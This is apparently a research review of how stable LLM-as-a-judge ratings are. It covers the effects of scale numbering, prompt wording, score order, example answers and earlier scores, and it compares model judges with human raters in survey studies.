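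For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation with human coherence ratings was 0.468 on the 1–5 scale but only 0.313 on the 2–6 scale, which shows that shifting the numbers can change the order of texts as well as the level of their scores. The correction left the first correlation almost unchanged at 0.470 and raised the second to 0.426. It therefore helped mainly where the change of scale had lowered the correlation, as expected if a shared preference for certain scores caused the drop. For Llama, the correction raised the correlation on two scales and slightly lowered it on the other two.

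### Where do favourite numbers come from?

The usual suggestion is that some numbers are more common in the text models learn from. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) offers this explanation for a similar pattern in confidence ratings, where a model answers a question and then states how sure it is. On a 0–100 scale, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 in 68.4% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

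Changing the ends of the scale reduced the models' preference for multiples of five but did not eliminate it. On a scale from 3 to 38, 58% to 68% of ratings were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 whole numbers (about 19%) are. Between 9% and 21% of ratings fell well outside the permitted range. On a scale from 60 to 100, the ratings clustered near the top.

Dai and Wang also examined the next-token probabilities of two models. On the 0–100 scale, over 92% of the probability they examined was on multiples of five, so the preference for these numbers is present before the software picks a token at random. This doesn't show that the preference comes from how often numbers appear in training text, because a model's ratings are drawn from these probabilities and would match them whatever the cause.

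The random numbers that models choose suggest that they probably don't favour round numbers in general. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number and computed the exact probability of each answer without sampling. The study compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. Base models gave multiples of ten, excluding the ends of the range, about as much probability as they would get if every number were equally likely. The instruction-trained models gave them at most 12% of that, and almost never chose the lowest or highest number. A small Gemma model put nearly all its probability on 17.

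These habits are the reverse of those in ratings, where models favour multiples of five and often the maximum. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a number from 1 to 100 picked 42 in 78% of requests. When the prompt ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of cases. People have a similar idea of what looks random and avoid multiples of ten for that reason (*Deterministic or probabilistic?*, 2025). The favoured numbers therefore depend on the task. A model may well produce the kind of number that people usually write in a given situation, such as an irregular one for a random pick and a round one for a rating, but neither experiment tests this for ratings.

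The best evidence for a link with training text concerns arithmetic. In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are the most common, a pattern called Benford's law. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found this pattern in a large training collection. They also found that models wrote too many small digits in sums whose correct answers used all digits equally. The digit preferences of units inside the models had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the collection.

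Shao and colleagues then switched off the 0.01% of these units that most favoured the digit 1. In one Llama model, the share of 1s in answers to one task fell from 16.3% to 11.2%. The change corrected some answers but made others wrong, so accuracy hardly moved. The experiment shows that specific units make a model more likely to produce a particular digit. Shao and colleagues don't claim that the preference came from training text, and a bias towards small digits wouldn't explain why judges give high scores.

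### What happens inside a judge

If a judge evaluates the text first and picks a number afterwards, the scale could affect only the choice of number. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) provides some evidence for this order. Vasava and Jiang studied Themis and Prometheus, two open models trained specifically as judges, while the models rated news summaries from 1 to 5. Each summary had a clean version and a version with a planted error, such as a wrong name or verb tense.

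A language model processes text in layers, 32 of them in these two models. Vasava and Jiang ran the faulty summary through the judge but replaced part of the computation at one layer with the values from the clean summary, then measured how far the rating moved back:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here $X$ is a measure of the judge's output, such as its expected rating. A value of 1 means the replacement fully restored the clean rating, and 0 means it changed nothing.

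The first few layers registered the error at the word where it occurred. Around layers 13 to 15 in Themis, information about the error reached the position where the model would write its score, and later layers turned it into a rating. The rating numbers had almost no probability until about layer 22, then became much more probable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. A Llama model without judge training showed much the same sequence, with the number emerging at layer 28.

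So these judges register errors well before they produce a number, and a habit of favouring certain numbers could still distort the score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) argues more generally that superficial features of a text affect scores through internal patterns that researchers can manipulate. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found that, across fifty judges, reading preferences from a model's internal state gave better results than using its written verdict.

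But Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs in which the planted error changed the rating, so their results don't cover errors that a judge detected without changing its score. They also used a single scale, so it is still unknown whether replacing 1–5 with 6.2–7.2 would affect only the late layers or also the evaluation before them.

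## Does the wording around the scale change the verdict too?

The wording changes the verdict, and how much depends on the judge and on which part of the prompt changes. When researchers reverse a question, the most consistent LLM judges give contradictory verdicts on about 6% of texts, and the least consistent on more than half. Rewording a request without reversing it changes few yes-or-no verdicts but many scores on a five-point scale. Adding an example answer or an earlier score can change the results further, but these also give the judge information, so a changed score isn't necessarily a mistake.

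### Opposite questions

A judge that answers yes to "is this comment toxic?" should answer no to "is this comment non-toxic?", and vice versa, wherever it draws the line between toxic and non-toxic. If it gives the same answer to both, it contradicts itself, and we can detect this without knowing the right answer.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, put such pairs of questions to 14 judges. They used 1,000 texts for toxicity, 1,000 answers to factual questions (truthful or not truthful?) and 1,000 sentences (grammatically correct or incorrect?). A further 300 items were chatbot responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to get help with something prohibited. There the judge had to decide whether the response provided concrete guidance, or whether it avoided doing so. This is how often seven of the judges contradicted themselves:

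| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean towards yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
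| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |

A consistent judge says yes exactly half the time, because every text gets one yes and one no. The last column shows how far each judge's share of yes answers is from half, in percentage points. All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the six Qwen models split evenly. Most of these leans are small, except that of Qwen 2.5 3B, whose figures imply that it answered no to both questions for nearly half the texts. The smallest Llama model contradicted itself most but had almost no lean, because it said yes to both questions about as often as it said no to both.

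Random variation explains little of this, at least for GPT-5-mini. When Hwang and colleagues ran it three times on identical prompts, its answers differed in only 0.8% of cases.

The contradictions probably have more than one cause. Some judges may misread the negative. Qwen 2.5 14B gave the same answer to "toxic" and "non-toxic" for 70.9% of texts, above the 50% expected from random answers, yet it handled "correct" and "incorrect" well. In other cases the judge seems to shift its threshold. GPT-5 judged a response to a request for a video game glorifying violence against civilians. It answered yes when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, because the response listed specific design elements. It also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, because the description was generic. Either reason is defensible for a borderline response, but the two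 answers contradict each other.

A pair of opposite questions doesn't show which of the two answers the wording distorted. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a design that could help. It compares the yes/no, "do you agree" and "do you disagree" versions of each question against a neutral baseline version that offers both options.

### Which one is worse?

In pairwise judging, a judge that picks response A as the more helpful of two should pick B as the less helpful. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested this on three "typed decision models", Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. These models take a question with a fixed set of options and return a choice or score with probabilities, without writing an explanation. The study collected 702,000 judgements of humour, helpfulness and summaries.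 It included no ordinary LLM judges, so its figures may not carry over to them.

In 67.7% of 1,500 pairs, Clef chose the same response when asked which was more helpful and when asked which was less helpful. It seems to have often answered the usual question instead of the reversed one. For summaries, its agreement with human preferences fell from 74.4% to 51.1%, about chance. Perplexity's model gave contradictory answers in only 9% to 11% of pairs, and its agreement with people hardly changed.

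### The same question in other words

A reversed question tests whether a judge can handle negation as well as whether its verdict is stable. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, therefore kept every question pointing the same way. One of their prompts asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate", and both want a yes if it is. (They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one prompt reversed the meaning of yes and no, so judges that answered correctly appeared to contradict themselves.)

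The benchmark has 880 items and covers 25 judges, none of them from OpenAI. Each judge saw each item under two wordings and saw each wording twice. The cost of rewording is calculated much as in Yorke's experiment, as agreement on identical prompts minus agreement across the two wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, gave the same coherence score 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% when the wording changed, a cost of 20.6 percentage points. The averages were:

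| Task | Possible answers | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss of less than 2 points as too small to matter. After they allowed for possible similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above that threshold.

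Coherence here means how well a summary holds together as a text. The benchmark contains no word lists from topic models, so it doesn't show how much rewording would change a topic's coherence score.

On this task, the loss ranged from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for a small Llama model. Wording can also change which judges are stricter than others. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), where models graded essays, the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient stayed the same across prompt wordings in Portuguese but not in English.

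### Why yes or no can hide a drift

Much of the difference between coherence and the other tasks comes from the number of possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the coherence scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) and repeated the calculation, the average cost fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. The reduction averaged 58.6% across judges. The remaining cost was about 1.3 times the cost for factual accuracy, down from three times.

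Suppose a change in wording lowers a judge's evaluation of a summary from 0.90 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounded to the nearest of five scores, the evaluation falls from 5 to 4, which counts as a disagreement. If the only question is whether the summary is good, the answer is yes both times, so the same change in the evaluation is visible only on the five-point scale.

Most disagreements on the full scale were of one point, and the collapsed scale still counts those between 3 and 4. If the disagreements had been spread evenly over the four boundaries between scores, collapsing the scale would have removed about three-quarters of them. It removed fewer, perhaps because many summaries lay near the boundary between 3 and 4. Dividing the scale at a different point would have given a different percentage.

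The small effect of wording on the two-answer tasks therefore doesn't prove that judges are steadier there. A judge whose probability of choosing the first passage falls from 0.95 to 0.60 will usually choose it under both wordings. The same drop could reverse the judge's usual choice if the two passages were more closely matched.

Random variation can hide the effect of wording too. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that a judge gives answer $k$ under the two wordings. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$, while two runs with the same wording agree, on average, with probability $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k^2 + q_k^2)$. The expected cost of rewording is the difference:

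$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Random variation in a judge's ratings can hide the effect of rewording. A judge that always gives 4 under one wording and always 3 under the other agrees with itself on all identical prompts and never across wordings, a drop of 100 points. One that gives 4 in 60% of runs and 3 in the rest, and reverses those proportions under the other wording, agrees with itself 52% of the time on identical prompts and 48% across wordings, a drop of only 4 points. When Claude Haiku ran inside an agent program that sent it fifty items at a time, its agreement with itself on identical coherence prompts fell to 68.4%, and the apparent effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. The averages above therefore leave out any judge that agreed with itself on less than 90% of identical prompts for that task.

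### The list of scores

A prompt that describes each score can list the descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, or call the scores A to E or i to v, without giving the judge any new information. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested these changes on five judges at temperature zero. The table shows the share of scores that changed on one of their four datasets, which contains 2,780 chatbot responses. The last column is for a prompt that included an example answer worth full marks.

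| Judge | From 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

Most of these changes were small. Reversing the order moved GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points, or about 1.2 points if we count only the scores that changed.

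Li, Dou and colleagues report no repeat runs with the original prompt, so it is unclear how many scores would have changed without any rewording. In JudgeSense, also at temperature zero, Qwen3-8B gave the same coherence score on only 72.8% of identical prompts, compared with 97.6% for Qwen3-32B. Noise could therefore explain a good part of the smaller model's 46.2%, but probably much less of the larger model's 28.6%.

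Reordering the list did not consistently reduce agreement with human scores. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on this dataset was 0.567 with the usual order, 0.584 with the reverse order and 0.595 with a random one. For Qwen3-8B, the random order lowered the correlation from 0.509 to 0.483. The conventional prompt is thus one arbitrary choice among several, and there is no special reason to treat its scores as the judge's real ones.

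In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) suggest this happens because a list of described scores resembles a multiple-choice question, and language models tend to prefer options in certain positions. They also found that when one prompt covers several criteria, the order of the criteria shifts the scores.

The order and labels of the two texts in a pairwise prompt can similarly affect the verdict. Agrawal and Mamidi swapped these separately and found that Jev gave the second of two summaries 6.1 percentage points more probability than the first, whatever its label. Clef's verdicts depended on the label, not the position. It favoured the text labelled A by 8.6 points when judging humour and the one labelled B by 8.2 points when judging summaries. Marking the source of both summaries as "Not provided", which adds no information, still lowered Jev's probability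 for the first one by 4.7 points.

### An example answer

A framing effect is a change in the verdict when the substance stays the same. An example answer adds substance because it can show the judge what a correct solution looks like and how good an answer must be to earn the top score. The judge should therefore take it into account.

In Li, Dou and colleagues' experiment, adding an example with the full mark of 5 changed more of GPT-4o's scores than any other alteration and brought them closer to human scores. GPT-4o's rank correlation with people rose from 0.567 in a single run without the example to 0.605 with the example and a majority vote over three runs. On another dataset, it rose from 0.553 to 0.634. The vote may have contributed to these gains, but full-mark examples also did consistently well in the comparison of different examples.

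Examples labelled 1 to 4 were less helpful. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give other responses a score similar to the example's. An example labelled 3 shows what a 3 looks like, but it is no reason to give a different response a 3.

### An earlier score left in view

Some systems have a model revise a text until a judge accepts it, and the judge may see the score from the previous round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, including summaries, stories and computer code. The scale ran from 0 to 5, with 4 needed for acceptance. One version of the prompt had no history, another described the text as a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number below 4. With 100 runs at each of four temperatures, the study attempted 192,000 evaluations.

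The full history lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by an average of 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, compared with no history. Scores from four other judges fell by between 0.07 and 0.27 points, and those from two Llama models barely changed. The share of evaluations that reached 4 fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The earlier score was unrelated to the text, but the prompt presented it as a real evaluation. A person who learned that a colleague had given a draft 2.5 might reasonably look harder for faults. If the judges used the score as evidence, an earlier 1.0 should have lowered their ratings more than an earlier 3.9.

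Mentioning a text's history had mixed effects on GPT-4.1's scores. One story averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. The new score was in the 4s whether the earlier one was 1.0 or 3.9, which looks more like a reaction to seeing a history than weighing the evidence. On one summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. The attempt number and the earlier score always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

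Telling the model to disregard the history only partly worked. On the same summary, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the rating, but including a history still lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.46 points, about as much as without the instruction (0.43). Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The warning worked better with categories. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 219 business messages by whether they complied with the rules. When they showed it a wrong label as the earlier verdict, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not they showed the wrong label.

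### What other readers thought

Agrawal and Mamidi added made-up endorsements to their pairs. One text carried the note that 80% of previous readers had preferred it, and the other that 20% had. They then swapped the notes. The table compares how often the choice changed with how often it changed when they simply repeated the request:

| Model | Humour | Helpfulness | Summaries | Identical request |
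|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 22.0% | 18.3% | 16.2% | 1.7% to 3.2% |
| Clef Flash | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 2.7% to 3.2% |
| Perplexity Decider | 40.4% | 27.1% | 34.2% | under 0.1% |

Perplexity's model was both the most repeatable of the three and the most easily swayed.

The prompt told the models to judge only the text and treat the feedback as separate, so they failed to follow an instruction when they went along with the endorsements. Doing so would have made sense if the endorsements had been real, especially for humour, because the human standard in that task was what most of five readers found funnier, and the opinion of earlier readers is good evidence of that. Compared with notes that gave no feedback, the false notes lowered Perplexity's agreement with people on humour by 4.6 or 6.0 percentage points, depending on which text had the 80%.

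Author labels had an even larger effect in one case. Swapping which of two summaries was labelled human-written and which AI-written changed 39.5% of Clef's choices. Clef was given both summaries and the original post, so it didn't need to rely on authorship, which might be a weak clue to quality when a judge can't see the text.

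## Are human ratings any steadier?

People's ratings also shift when the numbers on a scale or the wording of a question change. It is less clear whether people are steadier than LLM judges. Li and colleagues could have answered this, since they had twelve people and six LLM judges rate the same texts on three scales, but they report each rater's consistency across scales only for the LLM judges.

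### A ladder from −5 to 5

In July 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw an eleven-rung ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but the rungs were numbered 0 to 10 for some people and −5 to 5 for others. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports that 34% of the first group chose a number from 0 to 5, while only 13% of the second group chose the matching numbers, −5 to 0, including 4% who chose a negative number.

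The average answer, converted to a 0 to 10 scale, was 6.4 on one ladder and 7.3 on the other, a normalised difference of 0.09. This is close to the 0.085 by which the ratings from Jo and colleagues' judges shifted when the sign of the scale changed. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because each German saw only one ladder, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a group average. If the same people had used both ladders, their individual answers would probably have shifted by more than 0.09.

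The shift was much the same when students rated their parents in an anonymous questionnaire, which suggests that it isn't just due to a reluctance to give oneself a negative score. Schwarz and colleagues think people use the numbers to work out what the labels mean. Next to a 0, "not at all successful" suggests a lack of success, and next to a −5 it suggests failure. To test this, they showed 22 students another person's self-rated health. When the rating was 1 on a 0–10 scale, the students guessed that the person had seen a doctor 1.0 times in the past month. When it was −4 on a −5 to 5 scale, which is the equivalent position, they guessed 2.2 times.

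*The numeric values of rating scales* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1995) repeated the result with 412 adults surveyed by mail and telephone. *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales* (Tourangeau and colleagues, 2007) describes two experiments in web surveys. According to Jo and colleagues, numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 instead of 1 to 7 moved answers towards the positive end.

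But negative numbers on a scale don't always push answers up. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) analysed a survey that asked 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain to rate the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When asked about the effect on people in the world, 82% chose a number below the middle on the −5 to 5 scale, compared with 71% on the 0–10 scale. The averages for all five questions were lower on the scale with negative numbers.

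Both results make sense if people read the 0 in the middle of a signed scale as "none". Someone with an ordinary career has had some success and goes above 0, while someone who expects climate change to do some harm goes below it. The middle of a 0–10 scale is 5, which doesn't suggest "none", and in both surveys more people chose the middle on that scale than on the signed one. Signed scales may have raised the judges' toxicity scores in the same way. This can't fully explain the results, because the most common answer about people in the world also moved, from 2 on the 0–10 scale to the bottom of the signed one.

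Cronbach's alpha, a standard check on how consistently people answer a set of related survey questions, would not have revealed the problem. It was 0.92 on both scales in Hungary and in Portugal, and 0.87 and 0.89 in Great Britain.

Verbal labels on every point of a scale seem to make people's ratings less sensitive to its numbers. In *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys* (Toepoel and Dillman, 2011), changing the numbers or spacing of a five-point scale affected answers only when the researchers had labelled just the ends. Labels may help less with language model judges, since some texts in Jo and colleagues' experiment changed category between signed and unsigned scales even when the labels were the same.

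### The wording of a statement

In the best-known framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described as lives saved, most people preferred to save 200 for certain rather than gamble on saving everyone. Most preferred the gamble when the same options were described as deaths.

Framing can also change how people rate simple statements. Bloem and Rahman (2024), in *What I say depends on how you ask*, asked 3,931 people in Bangladesh about mobile banking. One group saw "Mobile banking is easy to use" and the other saw "Mobile banking is hard to use". Five other statements also had opposite versions. The researchers counted an answer as favourable if the person agreed with a positive statement or disagreed with a negative one. Positive wording raised the share of favourable answers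 by 7 to 21 percentage points on all six statements.

The largest shift was for ease of use. Since people were randomly assigned to a version, roughly a fifth of them or more would have answered one version favourably but not the other. When Hwang and colleagues asked LLM judges opposite questions, the most consistent judges gave contradictory answers on about 6% of texts. The human answers here don't set a very high standard of consistency, though an opinion about banking and a verdict on a text are too different to compare fairly.

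Bloem and Rahman then combined the six answers into a single index, and conclude that framing can change the size, statistical significance and even the sign of the index's relationship with other facts about people. The change of sign is less dramatic than it sounds. These are the average scores on one version of the index, where higher means more favourable:

| | Original wording | Opposite wording |
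|---|---|---|
| Heads of household | 0.052 | −0.331 |
| Everyone else | 0.292 | −0.163 |
| Difference | −0.240 | −0.168 |

Changing the wording turns the average answer among heads of household from positive to negative, but they are less favourable than everyone else under both wordings. The gap between the groups shrinks by 30%, a change that is not statistically significant.

### Twelve people and six judges

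Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-v3.2 and the small Mistral 7B score 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students, six women and six men, scored 150 of the items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three scales. The students rated the same material on different scales about a week or more apart, to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores. All raters could give fractional scores, so the coarser scales did not force them to round.

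The table shows the absolute-agreement ICC between the three scales for three of the judges:

| Task | Llama | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.939 |
| Toxicity | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Moral choices | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.921 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.875 | 0.678 | 0.597 |
| Quality of chatbot answers | 0.868 | 0.680 | 0.479 |

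Across all six judges, the average ICC was 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for chatbot answers. Some of the inconsistency on open-ended tasks may be random variation, because the judges ran at temperature 1 and the study reports no repeat runs on the same scale. The ICC is also lower when items are similar in quality, which may have affected the result for chatbot answers.

Li and colleagues also measured how well people agreed with each other and how well judges did. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.957 for the people and 0.944 for the judges. However, these figures describe the average score of each panel, and averaging over twelve raters removes more disagreement than averaging over six. The ICC for a single rater follows from the ICC for a panel of $k$ raters:

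$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\text{ICC}_k}{k - (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_k}$$

For the people this gives $0.957 / (12 - 11 \times 0.957)$, or about 0.65, and for the judges about 0.74. The same conversion changes the picture for individual tasks:

| Task | Panel of 12 people | Panel of 6 judges | One person | One judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
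| Moral choices | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Quality of chatbot answers | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Individual model judges agreed with each other more than individual people did on the first four tasks, but much less on summaries and chatbot answers. Higher agreement doesn't mean higher accuracy, since judges can share the same mistakes. But the figures for people on open-ended tasks are high in large part because they average the ratings of a large panel. A researcher who hires one graduate student to rate summaries gets an ICC of about 0.53, not the panel's 0.93.

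### Is 0–5 the best scale?

The study's headline result is that people and judges agreed best on the 0–5 scale. This is the ICC between the two panels' average scores:

| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
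| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Quality of chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale came first on four of the six tasks, but its overall lead is small. The two panels' scores differed by an average of 11.1% of the scale's width on 0–5, 11.5% on 0–100 and 12.2% on 0–10. The best and worst scales therefore differ by about 0.05 points on a 0–5 scale.

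Li and colleagues give no margins of error. Treating the ICC like an ordinary correlation gives a rough margin of about ±0.04 for all 150 items and ±0.27 for a task with 25 items, such as truthfulness. Comparing scales on the same items is more precise, but a lead of 0.013 over the 0–100 scale is still weak evidence of a real difference. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 when only the temperature changed.

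The sample of raters is even smaller than the sample of items. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, and their agreement with the LLM judges fell from 0.839 to 0.751. Agreement among the six women was almost the same on both scales (0.933 and 0.932), and their agreement with the judges fell less, from 0.831 to 0.805. The judges agreed with each other slightly better on the 0–10 scale than on either of the other scales. The poor result for the 0–10 scale may therefore be due more to a few of the student raters than to the LLM judges.

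The 0–5 scale also wasn't best for every judge. Gemini and Mistral agreed slightly more with people on 0–100, and Llama did equally well on both. The results are a fair reason to try 0–5 alongside other scales, but they don't show that it is best in general, particularly for other kinds of raters or newer models.

### Rating the same thing twice

Human ratings can vary even when the scale stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

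They also used a second collection, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests asked for much the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the time a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The averages tell a more complicated story:

| Pair of requests | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
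| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, many people's ratings changed a lot but the average barely moved. Either random variation or people reacting to the wording in opposite ways could explain this. The average did change for the reactor, but the two requests may not be equivalent. One asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms" and the other how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown, and a reader could reasonably find the first more alarming.

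Ghafouri and colleagues followed this up with their own survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests. They report an average shift of 17.7 points between wordings, yet only about 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. Two people could hardly have moved the averages that far, so the survey adds little.

In the harm data, people with more consistent ratings judged the requests to be more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of requests. A judge that had agreed with the majority on those requests would then disagree with it, even if its own answers stayed the same.

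### When more than one rating is defensible

People can disagree about a rating without making an error. The readers who gave the same topic different labels had each found a reasonable way to connect its words. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when more than one answer can be correct. Researchers usually make each person pick one answer and treat the majority's choice as the right one, which can lead them to choose the wrong model as a judge.

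Suppose people rate 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. (The numbers are invented.) For 60 comments only one answer is reasonable, and for the other 40 both are. When both are reasonable, people pick "not toxic". Now compare two judges:

- Judge A gets all 60 clear comments right and answers "toxic" for the 40 ambiguous ones. It agrees with people on 60 comments.
- Judge B gets 10 of the clear comments wrong and answers "not toxic" for the 40 ambiguous ones. It agrees with people on 90 comments.

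Judge B ranks higher on the usual test, although all of judge A's answers were defensible and ten of judge B's were not. Judge A would rank higher if people could tick both answers.

In the final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected by a method that allowed several reasonable answers. The gap on a typical task may be much smaller.

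If the right rating for a summary is indeterminate, so that both 3 and 4 out of 5 are defensible, a rater who gives it 0.50 on one scale and 0.75 on another hasn't necessarily made a mistake on either. A shift from 0.1 to 0.9 is much harder to justify.

### What agreement with people can establish

If people's ratings depend on the scale, a judge's agreement with them does too. Suppose a judge reads people's life stories and estimates how successful they feel, and its average estimate for the Germans in 1988 is 0.64. That matches the average answer on the 0–10 ladder but is 0.09 below the average on the −5 to 5 ladder. More interviews would make both averages more precise, but they wouldn't show which ladder to use.

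A high correlation or ICC with human ratings is therefore evidence about a judge on one scale, with one wording and one group of people. If agreement is lower on another scale, the judge's ratings may have changed, or the people's, or both. Agreement is even harder to interpret when people and the judge use different scales. A researcher can normalise human ratings from 0 to 10 and judge scores from −5 to 5, but this doesn't correct for what people or models take the 0 to mean.

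GPT-5-mini's tendency to give scores of 7.0 is a fault whether or not people share it. In mathematics, at least, scores can be checked against a right answer. For toxicity or the quality of a summary, there may be only more ratings to check against, and then somebody has to decide what the numbers should mean before asking whether people or model judges use them correctly.

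## Is there a stable judgement beneath the number?

There is probably a stable judgement beneath the number when the differences between items are large. When they are small, a model's order of preference often changes with the question, and even strong judges sometimes give contradictory verdicts. Much of the evidence comes from pairwise verdicts and moral choices, and none of it from topic coherence, so it bears only indirectly on ratings of word lists.

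### Three explanations for an unstable score

Suppose a judge scores the same texts under two prompts and the scores differ. There are three main explanations:

- **A fixed judgement on a shifting scale.** The model evaluates each text the same way every time, but the prompt changes how the evaluation becomes a number. The level of the scores moves and their order survives, apart from ties that rounding creates. Some judges that separate right from wrong answers well, while their scores shift with the scale, may fit this description.
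- **A noisy judgement.** Each run adds random error to a fixed evaluation. The order varies from run to run, but with enough runs the averages settle into the same order under every prompt.
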